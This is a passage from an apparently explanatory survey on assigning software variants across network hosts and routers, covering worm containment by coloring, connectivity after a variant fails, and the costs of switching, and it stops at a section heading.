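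In a dense network, a second exploit is enough to remove most of the advantage over random placement. Take the random graph of 1,000 hosts with 15 neighbors each, where a local rule with ten variants leaves almost no same-variant links. Each host has about 15/9, or 1.7, neighbors on any one of the other nine variants. This is above the threshold of 1 at which large clusters form. The same calculation as for random placement gives approximately:

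| Exploits | Hosts with a flaw | Largest cluster, random placement | Largest cluster, coloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 58 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 188 | 135 |
| 3 | 300 | 296 | 288 |

To prevent large clusters in this graph when an attacker has $m$ exploits, random placement needs more than $15m$ variants and a proper coloring needs more than $15(m-1)+1$. For two exploits, random placement needs more than 30 variants and a proper coloring more than 16, and few defenders have enough for either method.

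Garcia and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs exploits for several unknown flaws takes longer to find those flaws, and that the vendor may have fixed the first by the time the attacker finds the last. The delay protects only networks that install fixes promptly. Exploits for known flaws are easy to collect, and the Evooo1Bot malware of 2026 included ten.

### Minimizing similarity over the links

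Once variants overlap to different degrees, "same or different" is too coarse a test for a link. Li and colleagues give every link a cost equal to the similarity of the products at its two ends. A host usually runs several kinds of software, which they call services, such as an operating system, a browser and a database. If $x_{is}$ is the product that host $i$ uses for service $s$, the planner looks for the assignment that minimizes

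$$\sum_{(i,j)} \sum_{s} \mathrm{sim}(x_{is},\,x_{js}),$$

where the first sum runs over all links and the second over the services that both hosts provide. With one service, and a score of 1 for identical products and 0 for all others, this total is simply the number of same-variant links, so Max $q$-Cut is a special case.

Minimizing the new objective can produce a same-variant link even when one could be avoided. Suppose a host has two neighbors on Windows 10 and one on Ubuntu, and can run either Windows 8.1 or Ubuntu. Windows 8.1 would avoid every same-variant link but add $2 \times 0.70 = 1.40$ to the objective, while Ubuntu would create one such link and add only 1.

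#### Constraints and solver

Planners have little freedom in industrial control systems, which run plants and pipelines. For instance, Siemens's control software WinCC needs Windows, and operators often can't replace old machines. Li and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that depends on the host alone. It is very high for a forbidden combination, such as Internet Explorer on Ubuntu, so the solver avoids it. They also limit each host to a list of products it can run.

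The problem is NP-hard, and Li and colleagues use an approximate method called sequential tree-reweighted message passing, or TRW-S. In methods of this kind, a message from one host to a neighbor lists, for each product the neighbor could run, the lowest cost possible on the sender's side if the neighbor ran it. The algorithm updates the messages host by host until they settle, then picks the product with the lowest combined cost for each host. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took about seven seconds for a network of 10,000 hosts, each with three links and three services, and about three minutes for 6,000 hosts, each with 40 links and 30 services.

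#### Results on a control network

The case study has 29 hosts, from office computers to the servers that control plant equipment. The attack is modeled on Stuxnet. An attacker with one exploit each for an operating system, a browser and a database enters through an office computer and tries to reach a particular control server. Li and colleagues calculated the attacker's probability of success under several assignments.

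| Assignment | Probability of reaching the server |
|---|---|
| Same products wherever possible | 1.05% |
| Random | 0.27% |
| Optimized, with fixed products and forbidden combinations | 0.15% |
| Optimized, with fixed products on four hosts | 0.15% |
| Optimized, without these extra constraints | 0.09% |

The unconstrained plan's risk was a twelfth of the uniform network's and a third of the random assignment's. The percentages mean little, because they depend on an assumed 8% chance that a new exploit succeeds. The comparison with random placement also uses only one random assignment, and another could have done better or worse.

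Li and colleagues also simulated how long an attack takes from five starting points, with 1,000 runs for each. Under the unconstrained plan, an attack took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as in the uniform network. With all the constraints in place, that advantage disappeared for two of the starting points, and from one of them the attacker was slightly faster. A few hosts that have to run a particular product can leave an easy route open, however well the planner assigns products to the rest.

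In an artificial network of 30 hosts, increasing the number of products available for each service from three to seven reduced the attacker's probability of success to about an eighth.

#### Why links don't fail separately

A deeper problem is that the risk calculation treats each link as an independent chance for the exploit to fail. In an introductory example with two products and a similarity of 0.5, Li and colleagues put the risk to the target at about 0.125, which is the product of three independent chances of one half. But if both products share a flaw, every host that runs either one has it. The worm then crosses all the links, so the risk is closer to 0.5.

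Suppose a fifth of the flaws in each variant of the checkerboard also affect the other. A worm that exploits one flaw then infects one host four times out of five and all 10,000 hosts one time in five, for an average of about 2,000. If it instead had an independent 20% chance of crossing each link, it would typically infect only a few hosts. To account for shared flaws, a planner can take the known flaws one at a time, treat all products that contain the flaw as one color, find the clusters and average their sizes. The total similarity is faster to compute, but it can't distinguish many small outbreaks from an occasional loss of the whole network.

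### Paying for diversity

Switching a host to another product costs money and takes staff time. According to Li and colleagues, a 2016 paper by Borbor and colleagues on diversifying network services included cost limits in the search for diverse assignments. Under a cost limit, planners have to decide which hosts are worth switching first instead of which assignment is best.

In the six-host office, suppose all hosts run variant 1 and each switch to variant 2 costs the same. Switching C, which connects the two groups, removes three of the seven same-variant links and cuts the largest cluster from six hosts to three. Switching E as well gives the best result possible with two variants, so a third switch would add cost without improving the result. In larger networks, a planner could add prices to the host costs in Li and colleagues' objective and raise the weight on prices until the plan fits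 the budget.

Without a planner, each owner has a reason to leave the expense to somebody else. Neti and colleagues describe two hosts that run the same flawed product. Switching costs an owner $c_w$, and if both hosts end up on the same product, each owner bears an extra cost $c_2$ for the common risk. When $c_w$ is below $c_2$, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to switch. If they can't agree on which, the equilibrium is for each to stay with probability

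$$\frac{c_2 + c_w}{2c_2}.$$

With $c_2 = 10$ and $c_w = 4$, each owner stays 70% of the time. The hosts then end up on the same product 58% of the time, worse than the 50% they would get by choosing at random, and each owner's average cost is 7. If the owners coordinate, one has a cost of 4 and the other has none.

The same reluctance keeps a dominant product in the lead. In a version with many hosts, owners stop leaving the old product once the extra risk from its popularity no longer exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose there are 100 hosts and four products, each product's risk grows in proportion to its number of users, and switching costs as much as the risk from 20 additional users. The old product then keeps 40 hosts and each of the others gets 20. Neti and colleagues conclude that offering people alternatives isn't enough and that somebody should help distribute them.

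### Variants of different strength

A second variant may also be easier to attack than the first. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of finding an exploit for a strong product and an independent 20% chance of finding one for a weak product. On a complete graph, a monoculture of the strong product loses an average of 5% of its hosts a year. An even split between the two products loses an average of 12.5%, although it reduces the chance of losing every host at once from 5% to 1%. On a sparse graph, placement can make the weak product worthwhile, because an exploit for it exposes only small clusters of hosts.

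*A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games* puts strength into the assignment itself. The hosts are firewalls, VPN gateways and similar protections at electrical substations, and each available product has a strength score $c$, from 2 for the weakest to 10 for the strongest. Each protection also has a vulnerability $\Psi$, the likelihood of an attack through it multiplied by the effect of losing its substation on the power grid. The payoff for protection $v$ is

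$$U(v) = \sum_{w} \left| c(v)\,\Psi(v) - c(w)\,\Psi(w) \right|,$$

summed over its neighbors $w$. The protections at the most critical substations choose first and get the strongest products. Each protection has to avoid its neighbors' products, and the game ends when all of them have managed this.

The rule against matching neighbors is essential because the payoff alone can be higher for a matching product. Suppose a protection with a vulnerability of 1 has one neighbor, which has a vulnerability of 0.1 and runs the product with strength 10. Choosing the same product gives a payoff of $|10 - 1| = 9$, while choosing a different product with strength 8 gives 7. If both vulnerabilities were 1, the weakest product would have the highest payoff, because its strength differs most from that of the neighbor's product.

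In a test on a standard model of a 14-bus power grid, the attacker could break any product with a strength of 8 or less and targeted a critical substation. Under the game's assignment, the attack didn't spread and cut off 5 megawatts of demand. It cut off 129 megawatts under a random coloring and 140 under a greedy coloring that started with the best-connected hosts. But the game's assignment surrounded the entry points with the strongest product, which the attacker was assumed to be unable to break. The result is therefore better evidence about where to put the strongest product than about the value of variety.

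In a larger test with 118 buses, the greedy method needed only two products, so an attacker with two exploits could reach the whole network, as on the checkerboard. The game used three, and the same attacker could spread only to a few substations of lesser importance. The random coloring used five and also confined this attacker, although it did not take the products' strength into account.

### Counting the flaws along a path

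An attacker who wants one particular server needs only a path to it, not a large cluster. To measure how many different flaws that path requires, Zhang and colleagues divide the smallest number of distinct products on any path to the target by the smallest number of steps on any path. In their example, the attacker breaks into a web server, then a host that runs the remote login service SSH, then the target, which runs the same web server software as the first host. The shortest path has three steps, but the attacker can reuse the first exploit and needs only two, so the score is 2/3. A score of 1 means that reusing exploits gives the attacker no advantage. Computing the score exactly is NP-hard, so they approximate it by keeping only the most promising paths at each step.

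The minimum describes only the easiest attack, so a second metric estimates the probability of reaching the target by any path. It treats the ability to exploit a product as a single event that affects every host running it, so it doesn't wrongly count each link as a separate chance. Zhang and colleagues assume an 8% probability that the attacker can exploit a given product. A working exploit succeeds on each host that runs the product with a probability of 90%.

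| Route to the target | Same product on both hosts | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker must break both hosts | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Either host is enough | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Different products reduce the risk to a tenth when the attacker has to break one host after the other. When breaking either host is enough, different products nearly double the risk, because the attacker gets two chances to find a flaw. Coloring only by links doesn't account for this difference. If two web servers both connect to the same database host but not to each other, a proper coloring allows them to run the same product or different ones. The database is better protected if they run the same product and the database host runs a different one.

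## Keeping the network connected when one variant fails

Two web servers that share a database are safer against a break-in if they run the same product, but safer against an outage if they run different ones. Suppose each product has an independent 8% chance of failing within a year. The chance that the servers go down together is then 8% if they run the same product and about 0.6% if they run different ones.

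Variant placement also matters for the network as a whole, because many hosts relay traffic for others. A defective update or a denial-of-service attack can simultaneously disable every host that runs a particular variant, wherever those hosts are. Placement cannot prevent this, but a good placement keeps the remaining hosts connected to one another.

### A ring of twelve hosts

Suppose twelve hosts form a ring, with six running one variant and six running another. The administrator can alternate the variants, give each variant six consecutive hosts, or choose something in between. The table compares two cases, one in which a worm starts at one host and spreads along links, and one in which all six hosts running one variant fail.

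| Placement | Hosts lost to the worm | Largest group left after the worm | Hosts lost if a variant fails | Largest group left after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Arcs of two | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Arcs of three | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Arcs of six | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Alternating the variants around the ring protects best against the worm, but it is the worst arrangement when a variant fails, because the six hosts still working can't reach one another. If each variant runs on an arc of six adjacent hosts instead, the worm infects half the ring, but the hosts that survive a failure still form a single chain.

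With two variants, this conflict exists in any network. If variant 1 fails, the surviving hosts are those on variant 2, and they form the same groups as variant 2's same-variant clusters. Any placement that breaks up those clusters therefore also breaks up the survivors. With three or more variants, the conflict is less strict because links between hosts on different surviving variants can keep the survivors connected.

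### Contiguous regions in provider networks

Caballero and colleagues studied this problem for the routers of Internet providers. They call the simultaneous loss of all routers with one variant a color failure and measure what remains in two ways. One is the number of routers in the largest connected group, divided by the number of all routers. The other is the fraction of router pairs that can still reach each other. If the groups have sizes $L_1, L_2, \dots$ and the network has $n$ routers, this fraction is

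$$\frac{\sum_i L_i (L_i - 1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

Failed routers still count in $n$. Otherwise, a network that had lost all but two linked routers would get a perfect score. When one variant fails in the ring of twelve, the placement in arcs of six scores 0.5 on the first measure and 0.23 on the second, while the alternating placement scores 0.08 and 0.

Caballero and colleagues let each variant fail in turn and report both the average and the minimum score. The average alone can be misleading. On a 604-router map of the provider Sprint's network, one of their algorithms put 58 routers on one variant and 546 on the other. Losing the small group left 82% of router pairs connected, and losing the large one left 0.9%, for an average of 41%. An even split left about 25% connected whichever variant failed. The uneven split has the better average, even though one of its two failures disconnects nearly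 all pairs.

Both scores measure the network after a failure, not how often failures happen. If each variant has an independent 10% chance of failing, a ring of twelve hosts that all run the same variant has, on average, 90% of its hosts in the largest working group. Splitting the ring into two arcs of six, each with its own variant, also gives 90%, while alternating the two variants around the ring gives 82.5%. The two arcs therefore do no better than a single variant on average, but they cut the chance of losing every host from 10% to 1%.

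#### Why scattering the variants fails

In the longer version of their study, Caballero and colleagues tested ten algorithms. Several did about as badly as random placement. These ranked routers by importance, for instance by the number of neighbors or the number of shortest paths through them, and gave the top routers different variants so that no single variant's failure would remove them all. They distributed the variants very evenly, but they also scattered each variant over the whole network, so each failure removed routers throughout it.

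Region coloring did much better. It divides the network into as many contiguous regions as there are variants and gives each region one variant. If a variant fails, the network loses one region, and the rest keeps working because few routers elsewhere depend on that region. On the network of a Tier-1 provider, one of the large companies at the core of the Internet, region coloring had clearly higher average robustness than random placement with fewer than 14 variants.

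The regions have to be contiguous and similar in size. With five variants on the Tier-1 network, the partitioning algorithm produced a region in two pieces, and the minimum score dropped, probably because routers between the pieces lost their connection to the rest. Caballero and colleagues reran the algorithm, allowing larger differences in size, until every region was contiguous. Slightly uneven regions usually scored higher than perfectly even ones with gaps. On most of the provider networks they tested, the scores came close to those of a network in which every router links to every other, where a failure never disconnects the surviving routers.

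Random placement is less of a problem in networks with large hubs. Caballero and colleagues modeled the map of provider networks, in which each node is a whole network rather than a single router. In their model, each new node links to at least two earlier ones and is more likely to link to those that already have many links. A large connected group survives as long as more than about 15% of the nodes keep working. If one of two randomly placed variants fails, 50% keep working. The hubs that let a worm reach most hosts of its variant also keep the surviving nodes connected, so this is the same percolation result as in the study of worms. Caballero and colleagues warn that the model doesn't fit the network of routers inside one provider.

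#### Routers and their backups

Providers often install two copies of an important router and connect both to the same neighbors. Region coloring would give both copies the same variant, so they would fail together. Caballero and colleagues therefore give the two copies different variants before dividing the rest of the network into regions.

Few pairs of routers have exactly the same neighbors. To find the best backup for router $A$, the longer version of the study computes the fraction of $A$'s neighbors that router $B$ also has. Swapping $A$ and $B$ can change this fraction. For example, a router with 20 neighbors can fully replace one whose only three neighbors are among those 20, but the smaller router covers only 15% of the larger one's neighbors.

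Large providers also distinguish backbone routers, which carry traffic between regions, from access routers, which connect customers. The two kinds often can't run the same software. The planner then colors the backbone first, because the access routers depend on it, and afterwards divides the remaining variants evenly among the access routers. A customer with a single access router still loses service when that router fails. Customers who pay for two access routers should get ones that run different variants.

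#### Five variants are enough, and eight were not

The Tier-1 provider had a few hundred routers running eight variants, but over 90% of the routers ran one of just two. The backbone used only two variants. Caballero and colleagues compared the existing placement with two new ones that also used eight variants.

| Placement | Average share in largest group | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 71% | 5.5% |
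| Regions, any variant on any router | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Regions, separate variants for backbone and access | 85.5% | 76.0% |

If eight variants each run on an equal share of the routers, the failure of one removes an eighth of them, so at most 87.5% can stay connected. The unrestricted regions reach this figure on average. The more realistic plan, which keeps backbone and access variants apart, falls only slightly short. In the existing network, the failure of one backbone variant would have left about one router in eighteen in the largest connected group.

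The provider could have used fewer variants. Two for the backbone and three for access routers were enough for a worst case of at least 50% and an average of at least 75%, which Caballero and colleagues consider good robustness. An operator who can't accept losing half the network would need more. The figures cover only whether a path exists, and the surviving links might not have the capacity for all the redirected traffic.

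Caballero and colleagues expect rearranging existing variants to cost fairly little, because the provider already trains staff for all eight and makes the variants work together. They had no cost data to check this.

Later measurements suggest that one vendor still dominates most networks. *Third Time's Not a Charm* (2021) identified routers by their replies to a network management protocol. In more than 80% of networks, a single vendor had made at least 70% of the identified routers. The top vendor's share was typically lower in South America, Asia and Africa than in North America, Europe and Oceania. The method reaches only about a fifth of all routers, and any network where it finds just one router counts as 100% one vendor, so the 80% figure may be too high. Albakour, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Illuminating Router Vendor Diversity Within Providers and Along Network Paths*, more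 than doubled the coverage with nine simple probes per address and inferred vendors in over 6,700 networks. Attackers can send the same probes, so a provider can't rely on keeping its placement secret.

### The Diversity Assignment Problem

Newell and colleagues measure success by whether clients can still communicate, instead of counting routers. In their model, clients connect to routers, each router runs one variant, and each variant has a known probability of failing. An attacker with an exploit for a variant takes over every router running it at once, so a failure doesn't have to spread along links. Two clients are connected if some path between them uses only working routers.

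The expected connectivity of an assignment is the average fraction of client pairs that remain connected:

$$\sum_{F} P(F)\, c(F) .$$

The sum runs over every set $F$ of variants that could fail together, including the empty set. $P(F)$ is the probability that exactly those variants fail, and $c(F)$ is the fraction of client pairs still connected in that case. Newell and colleagues define the Diversity Assignment Problem as finding the assignment that maximizes this sum. They prove that it is NP-hard even for two variants.

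One of their examples has three clients and two variants, which fail with probabilities of 10% and 15%. Both variants work 76.5% of the time, and all three client pairs are then connected. In a poor assignment, either failure leaves one pair connected, so the expected connectivity is

$$0.765 + \frac{0.135 + 0.085}{3} = 0.838 .$$

Here 0.135 is the probability that only the weaker variant fails, and 0.085 the probability that only the stronger one does. In a better assignment of the same variants, all three pairs stay connected when only the weaker variant fails and two stay connected when only the stronger one fails, which gives 0.957. Using the stronger variant everywhere gives 0.9. The poor assignment is worse than a monoculture because most of its paths need both variants to work.

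#### The integer program

Newell and colleagues find the best assignment with an integer program, a type of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pair of router and variant has a variable that is 1 if the router runs that variant and 0 otherwise. Each router's variables must add up to 1.

The program counts connected clients by sending an imaginary flow through the network. For every source client and every set of failed variants, it follows these rules:

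1. The source client sends out as much flow as it can.
2. Every other client accepts at most one unit and passes nothing on.
3. Every working router passes on exactly as much flow as it receives.
4. Failed routers carry no flow.

The flow leaving the source then equals the number of clients the source can reach. The program weights each flow by the probability of the corresponding set of failures and maximizes the total. Three variants give eight possible sets of failures, so with ten clients the program solves 80 flow problems at once, one for each client and set of failures, all with the same assignment of variants.

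#### The greedy method

For larger networks, Newell and colleagues use a faster method that assigns variants one path at a time. For each client pair and variant, it finds the fewest unassigned routers that would have to run that variant to connect the pair through routers running only that variant. It then divides the gain in expected connectivity by the number of routers used, makes the assignment with the highest ratio, and repeats until no more pairs can gain a path. With ten clients and three variants, it compares at most 135 candidates per step.

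#### Results on a cloud network

The main test used a real cloud network with 20 routers in data centers around the world and ten clients, each connected to three routers. Newell and colleagues assumed three variants with failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Assignment | Expected connectivity | Client pairs cut off, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best single variant | 0.900 | 10% |
| Random, average of 100,000 | 0.931 | 6.9% |
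| Best two variants, optimal | 0.985 | 1.5% |
| Random, best of 100,000 | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| Three variants, greedy | 0.992 | 0.8% |
| Three variants, optimal | 0.997 | 0.3% |

All three variants fail together with a probability of $0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.003$, so no assignment can exceed 0.997. The optimal assignment reaches this limit because each variant alone connects all ten clients. Adding the weakest variant to the other two therefore cuts disconnections to a fifth, even though it fails twice as often as the strongest. This depends on each client having three connections, one to a router of each variant. A client with only one connection would lose service whenever its router failed.

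The greedy method took 0.38 seconds, compared with 396 seconds for the integer program. But the greedy method assigned too many routers to paths for the two stronger variants, so two clients lose contact with the others when only the weakest variant still works.

In the optimal assignment, each variant extends across the whole network and the three sets of routers are interwoven, whereas region coloring confines each variant to one part of the network. Region coloring is enough to keep the other routers connected if only one variant fails at a time. However, a client whose three routers all lie in the failed region would still lose service, and if two variants failed, even more clients would be cut off.

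### Is random placement worse than no diversity?

Newell and colleagues were surprised that random placement in many cases did worse than using the best single variant everywhere. In their 100,000 random assignments on the cloud network, however, only a minority did worse. Expected connectivity ranged from 0.751 to 0.988, and both the median, 0.937, and the average were above the single variant's 0.9.

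The comparison also assumes that the administrator knows which variant is strongest. An administrator who picks a single variant without knowing this gets 0.85 on average, below the 0.931 of random placement.

A bad random assignment can still give lower expected connectivity than any of the three variants alone, even the weakest, which gives 0.8. Newell and colleagues show an assignment from the worst 1% as a warning. Its expected connectivity is 0.811 in the text but 0.881 in the caption, and the 2015 version repeats both figures. Only 0.811 fits their comment that the assignment barely beats the weakest variant.

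The average random assignment cuts off client pairs 23 times as often as an optimal one, and the best of 100,000 random assignments still does so four times as often. Only 12 of the roughly 3.5 billion possible assignments are optimal, so a random draw has about a 1 in 290 million chance of finding one. An administrator has little reason to assign variants at random, since the greedy method takes less than a second.

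The optimal assignment is also fairly robust to wrong estimates of the failure probabilities. In tests on artificial networks with 25 routers, small errors in one variant's probability had little effect on the assignment's connectivity. Flaws shared between variants are more serious because they make the 0.997 too optimistic. In one example from the technical report by Newell and colleagues, dependence between the variants at a quarter of its maximum raises the probability that all three fail together from 0.3% to 2.7%.

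### What the network is for

Connecting as many client pairs as possible isn't always the right aim. Paxos, a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent, needs more than half of the copies to communicate, even if the others are temporarily unreachable. Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, which also cope with copies that an attacker controls, need a larger majority.

Newell and colleagues compared the three aims on a ring with 16 routers and 16 clients, using the same three failure probabilities. The clients hold the copies. Paxos needs nine clients to be in contact with one another, and the Byzantine protocol needs 11.

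| Assignment optimized for | Expected connectivity | Paxos keeps working | Byzantine protocol keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pairs | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Paxos | 0.831 | 0.985 | 0.765 |
| Byzantine protocol | 0.787 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The best assignment for connecting client pairs gives almost every host the strongest variant, because every break in a ring disconnects many pairs. For Paxos, the strongest and second-strongest variants can each connect nine clients alone, which requires two arcs on a ring. Paxos then stops only if both variants fail. For the Byzantine protocol, the best assignment uses all three variants and keeps 11 clients connected if at most one variant fails.

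Assigning variants for the wrong goal can be worse than having no diversity. The Byzantine protocol works 90% of the time with the near-monoculture but only 76.5% of the time with the assignment designed for Paxos, because it then needs both variants to work at once.

An operator can also give some client pairs more weight than others. In a version of the cloud network with four variants and four connections per client, Newell and colleagues gave one pair overwhelming priority. The best assignment kept that pair connected as long as any variant worked. Its overall expected connectivity was 0.995, compared with 0.998 when all pairs counted equally, so the other clients lost little connectivity.

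### Networks that grow

When a provider adds routers, the best assignment for the larger network may require new software on many of the old ones, which is hard to do on a service that runs around the clock. Newell and colleagues also studied an online version, which solves the same integer program but keeps the variants on existing routers fixed and chooses only those for the new ones. With four new routers and three variants, there are only 81 combinations, so this is usually quick to solve.

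They assigned variants optimally to eight of the cloud network's 20 routers, then added the others one, two or four at a time without knowing which would come next. They repeated this with 30 random starting sets and orders. On average, expected connectivity never fell below 95% of what a complete reassignment would have given. Adding routers one at a time instead of in groups of four made the result less than one percentage point worse.

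The gap grew as the first routers arrived and narrowed again toward the end, when the network had enough links for many different assignments to work well. If a complete reassignment scores 0.997, a score 95% as high is 0.947, which means client pairs lose contact about 18 times as often. An operator with strict requirements might therefore keep old variants for most expansions and occasionally reassign the whole network, for instance when routers are due for replacement anyway.

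### Choosing between containment and connectivity

The choice depends first on how an attack reaches its victims. If it can reach every host directly, as with defective updates, remote denial-of-service attacks and worms that scan the whole network, placement can help only with connectivity. If it can spread only from neighbor to neighbor, containment also protects connectivity. In the alternating ring, for example, 11 hosts remain connected after the worm.

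If both kinds of incident are possible, their frequency matters. Let $w$ be the fraction of incidents that spread only along links. In the ring of twelve with arcs of $s$ hosts, the largest group left has an average size of

$$w(12 - s) + (1-w)s = 12w + s(1 - 2w) .$$

Alternating is best if $w$ is above one half, and arcs of six are best if $w$ is below one half. Arcs of two or three are never best by this measure, but they avoid the worst result of each extreme. Coloring sensor fields by area is a similar compromise. The small cells limit a worm's spread, and the three other variants around each cell can carry the traffic if one variant fails.

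In many networks, the two aims concern different machines. Office computers rarely pass on traffic for one another, so an administrator can color them to limit the spread of e-mail worms without affecting anyone's connection. The administrator can then choose variants for the routers, which do pass on traffic, to keep the network connected if one variant fails.

#### Meeting both aims at once

More variants and more links can protect the same hosts against both worms and the failure of a variant. Suppose each host in the ring of twelve also has a link to the hosts two places away, and the hosts run variants 1, 2 and 3 in repeating order. No link connects two hosts running the same variant, so a worm with one exploit infects only one host. If all the hosts running one variant fail, the other eight still form a ring.

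*Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks* (2015) calls two nodes color-avoiding connected if, for every color, some path between them avoids that color. A host without this protection can still matter because it may lie on a path that two others need. *Color-avoiding connected spanning subgraphs with minimum number of edges* (2023) looks for the fewest links that keep a colored network connected after the loss of any one color. With three or more colors, $n$ hosts need at least $n$ links, and a ring that groups each variant's hosts into one arc reaches this minimum.

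Ruling out links between hosts with the same variant as well means the network needs more links. With three variants, every link then connects two different variants and survives only the failure of the third. Keeping $k$ surviving hosts connected takes at least $k - 1$ links. Each host survives two of the three possible failures, so the network needs at least $2n - 3$ links in total. For twelve hosts, that is 21, and the example above uses 24. With four variants, each link survives two failures, and the bound falls to $1.5n - 2$.

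Three variants are too few to keep the surviving hosts of the 100-by-100 grid connected whenever one variant fails, because that would need 19,997 links and the grid has 19,800. Four variants are enough if the rows alternate between two patterns, one alternating variants 1 and 2 and the other alternating 3 and 4. The failure of any one variant then leaves the other 7,500 hosts connected.

The conflict returns when several variants fail together. The surviving hosts form the same groups that a worm with exploits for all the surviving variants could infect. The five-variant pattern on the grid limits a worm with two exploits to two hosts, but if two variants fail, the 6,000 surviving hosts break up into strips of at most about 150 hosts. *Color-avoiding connected colorings and orientations* (2025) extends the definitions to any given number of colors lost at once and to several separate paths,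 so a planner can specify how many failures the network has to survive.

For the cloud network, a planner could add a rule to the integer program that no two linked routers may run the same variant. But clients that don't share a router would then need at least two working variants to communicate. With the failure probabilities above, two or more of the three variants work 94.1% of the time, so expected connectivity could exceed 0.941 only through client pairs that share a router. This figure is close to the average for random placement and far below 0.997. The rule makes sense only if worms that spread from router to router are a larger danger than failures of several variants at once.

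Reducing a dominant variant's share usually helps with both aims. It leaves fewer hosts for one exploit to infect, and *Color-avoiding percolation* (2016) finds that making dominant colors rarer also improves color-avoiding connectivity. This is a sensible first step for a provider like the one with two variants on over 90% of its routers, as long as the new variants form contiguous regions or complete paths of their own.

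## Putting an assignment into practice and maintaining it

A coloring fits only the link graph the planner used. Hosts later join, leave and form new links, and any of these changes can make a different assignment better. The administrator then has to decide which hosts are worth switching to another variant, who pays for the switch, and whether changing the links would be easier.

### How many hosts a repair touches

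*Dynamic Graph Coloring* (Barba, Cardinal and colleagues, 2017) counts how many hosts have to switch variants when a network changes. Removing a host or link keeps a proper coloring proper, as does adding a link between hosts with different variants. Only adding a host, or linking hosts with the same variant, can require a repair.

When a new link connects two hosts that run the same variant, only one of them has to change, provided there are more variants than any host has neighbors. Either host can take a variant that none of its neighbors runs, which it finds by asking all of them. Gil and Halldórsson (2026), in *Dynamic (Δ+1)-Coloring Against an Adaptive Adversary*, speed up this search for very large networks, but up to three hosts may then have to change variants. That is a bad trade for software, because reinstalling two more machines takes more work than asking 300 neighbors.

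With few variants, a single new link can force many hosts to switch variants. Suppose three mail servers have 99 clients each, and the hosts run two variants. In a proper coloring, each server runs one variant and all its clients run the other, and at least two of the three servers run the same variant. If the administrator links those two, one of them has to switch along with all its clients, which is 100 of the 300 hosts. Barba and colleagues point out that removing the link restores the original situation, so this can happen repeatedly.

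A third variant solves this case with one switch, but longer sequences of changes cause trouble for any fixed number of variants. Barba and colleagues prove that with $c$ variants, some sequences force an average number of switches per change that grows at least as fast as

$$n^{2/(c(c-1))}$$

in a network of $n$ hosts, even if two variants would always be enough for a planner who started afresh. For a million hosts and leaving out constant factors, this is 1,000,000 switches with two variants, 100 with three and 10 with four.

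Their own methods keep a proper coloring but may need many variants or many switches. For 10,000 hosts that two variants could always color, one method makes at most four switches per new host on average but may use 398 variants. The other uses at most six variants but may make 300 switches. Solomon and Wein (2019), in *Improved Dynamic Graph Coloring*, showed that a constant number of switches per change is possible if the number of variants grows roughly with the square of $\log n$. For 10,000 hosts, that square is about 177, so this doesn't help a defender with four variants either.

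The defender can avoid most of this work by accepting a few same-variant links. Leaving the two mail servers on the same variant after they are linked is surely better than reinstalling 100 machines. It creates one same-variant link and a cluster of two hosts, because all the clients run the other variant.

Color flipping keeps the number of switches low, because each switch reduces the number of same-variant links by at least one and only new links can increase it. In the long run, hosts therefore make at most one switch for each new same-variant link.

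An administrator can reduce the number of switches further by requiring each one to remove at least $r$ same-variant links. With $r = 3$, at most one switch occurs for every three new same-variant links. But a host with $k$ neighbors and $q$ variants to choose from may then keep up to two more same-variant neighbors than the usual limit of $k/q$. Newell and colleagues' method for growing networks never switches an existing router.

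### What variants cost to run

According to *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019), every additional variant adds work beyond reinstalling hosts, whether or not any host switches variants. Some security tools allow only programs whose signatures are on an approved list, so the list needs an entry for each variant. Each variant of critical software also has to pass reviews and live tests. An operator who tests one patch a month would run 48 rounds of testing a year with four variants, instead of 12 with one.

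A compiler can make variants without anyone having to write a program several times, but the more effective variants can be slow. Coffman and Gearhart built 100 variants of each test program with each of six techniques, then ran 123 known exploits against them. The technique that rearranges a program's flow of control most thoroughly stopped 66% of the exploits that take over a program, but it increased running time by about 360%. Four other techniques hardly slowed the programs but stopped few exploits. All six together stopped only 13% of the exploits that read secret data from memory.

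Switching can also expose hidden bugs. Three of the test programs crashed in their diversified versions because of faults that had not shown up in the ordinary build. Coffman and Gearhart regard this as a benefit for software testing, but it also means that a working mail server may crash after an administrator switches it.

### Changing the links instead

An administrator can also leave the software unchanged and block the links between hosts that run the same variant. In the six-host office, the mixed assignment leaves two same-variant links, A–B and E–F. If the administrator blocks both, a worm with one exploit can't spread, and the office stays connected through C and D. A and B then have to exchange files through C.

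In *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020) propose a scheme that does this automatically. It suits networks in which a central controller can change which hosts can communicate, such as software-defined networks, where controllers set the switches' forwarding rules.

The scheme first estimates how vulnerable each host is. Each program gets a value $v$ between 0 and 1, which is its score in CVSS, a public rating of software flaws, divided by ten. One weak program is enough to lose the host, so a host's vulnerability is

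$$1 - \prod (1 - v),$$

with the product running over all its programs. An attacker has to break every host along a path, so the vulnerability of a path is the product of its hosts' vulnerabilities. The host's score is the probability that it withstands attacks along the most dangerous paths nearby.

Suppose a host with a vulnerability of 0.4 has two neighbors, with vulnerabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The two paths have vulnerabilities of 0.20 and 0.12, so the score is $0.80 \times 0.88$, or about 0.70. Cutting the link to the more vulnerable neighbor raises the score to 0.88. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, not how likely an attacker is to exploit it, so these scores are more useful for ranking links than for estimating real probabilities.

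The controller then changes the network in two steps:

1. It cuts every same-variant link.
2. Depending on a setting, it either cuts more links or adds new ones between nearby hosts on different variants. It prefers cuts that raise the scores most and additions that lower them least. Well-connected hosts lose links, and poorly connected hosts gain them.

#### Results against coloring

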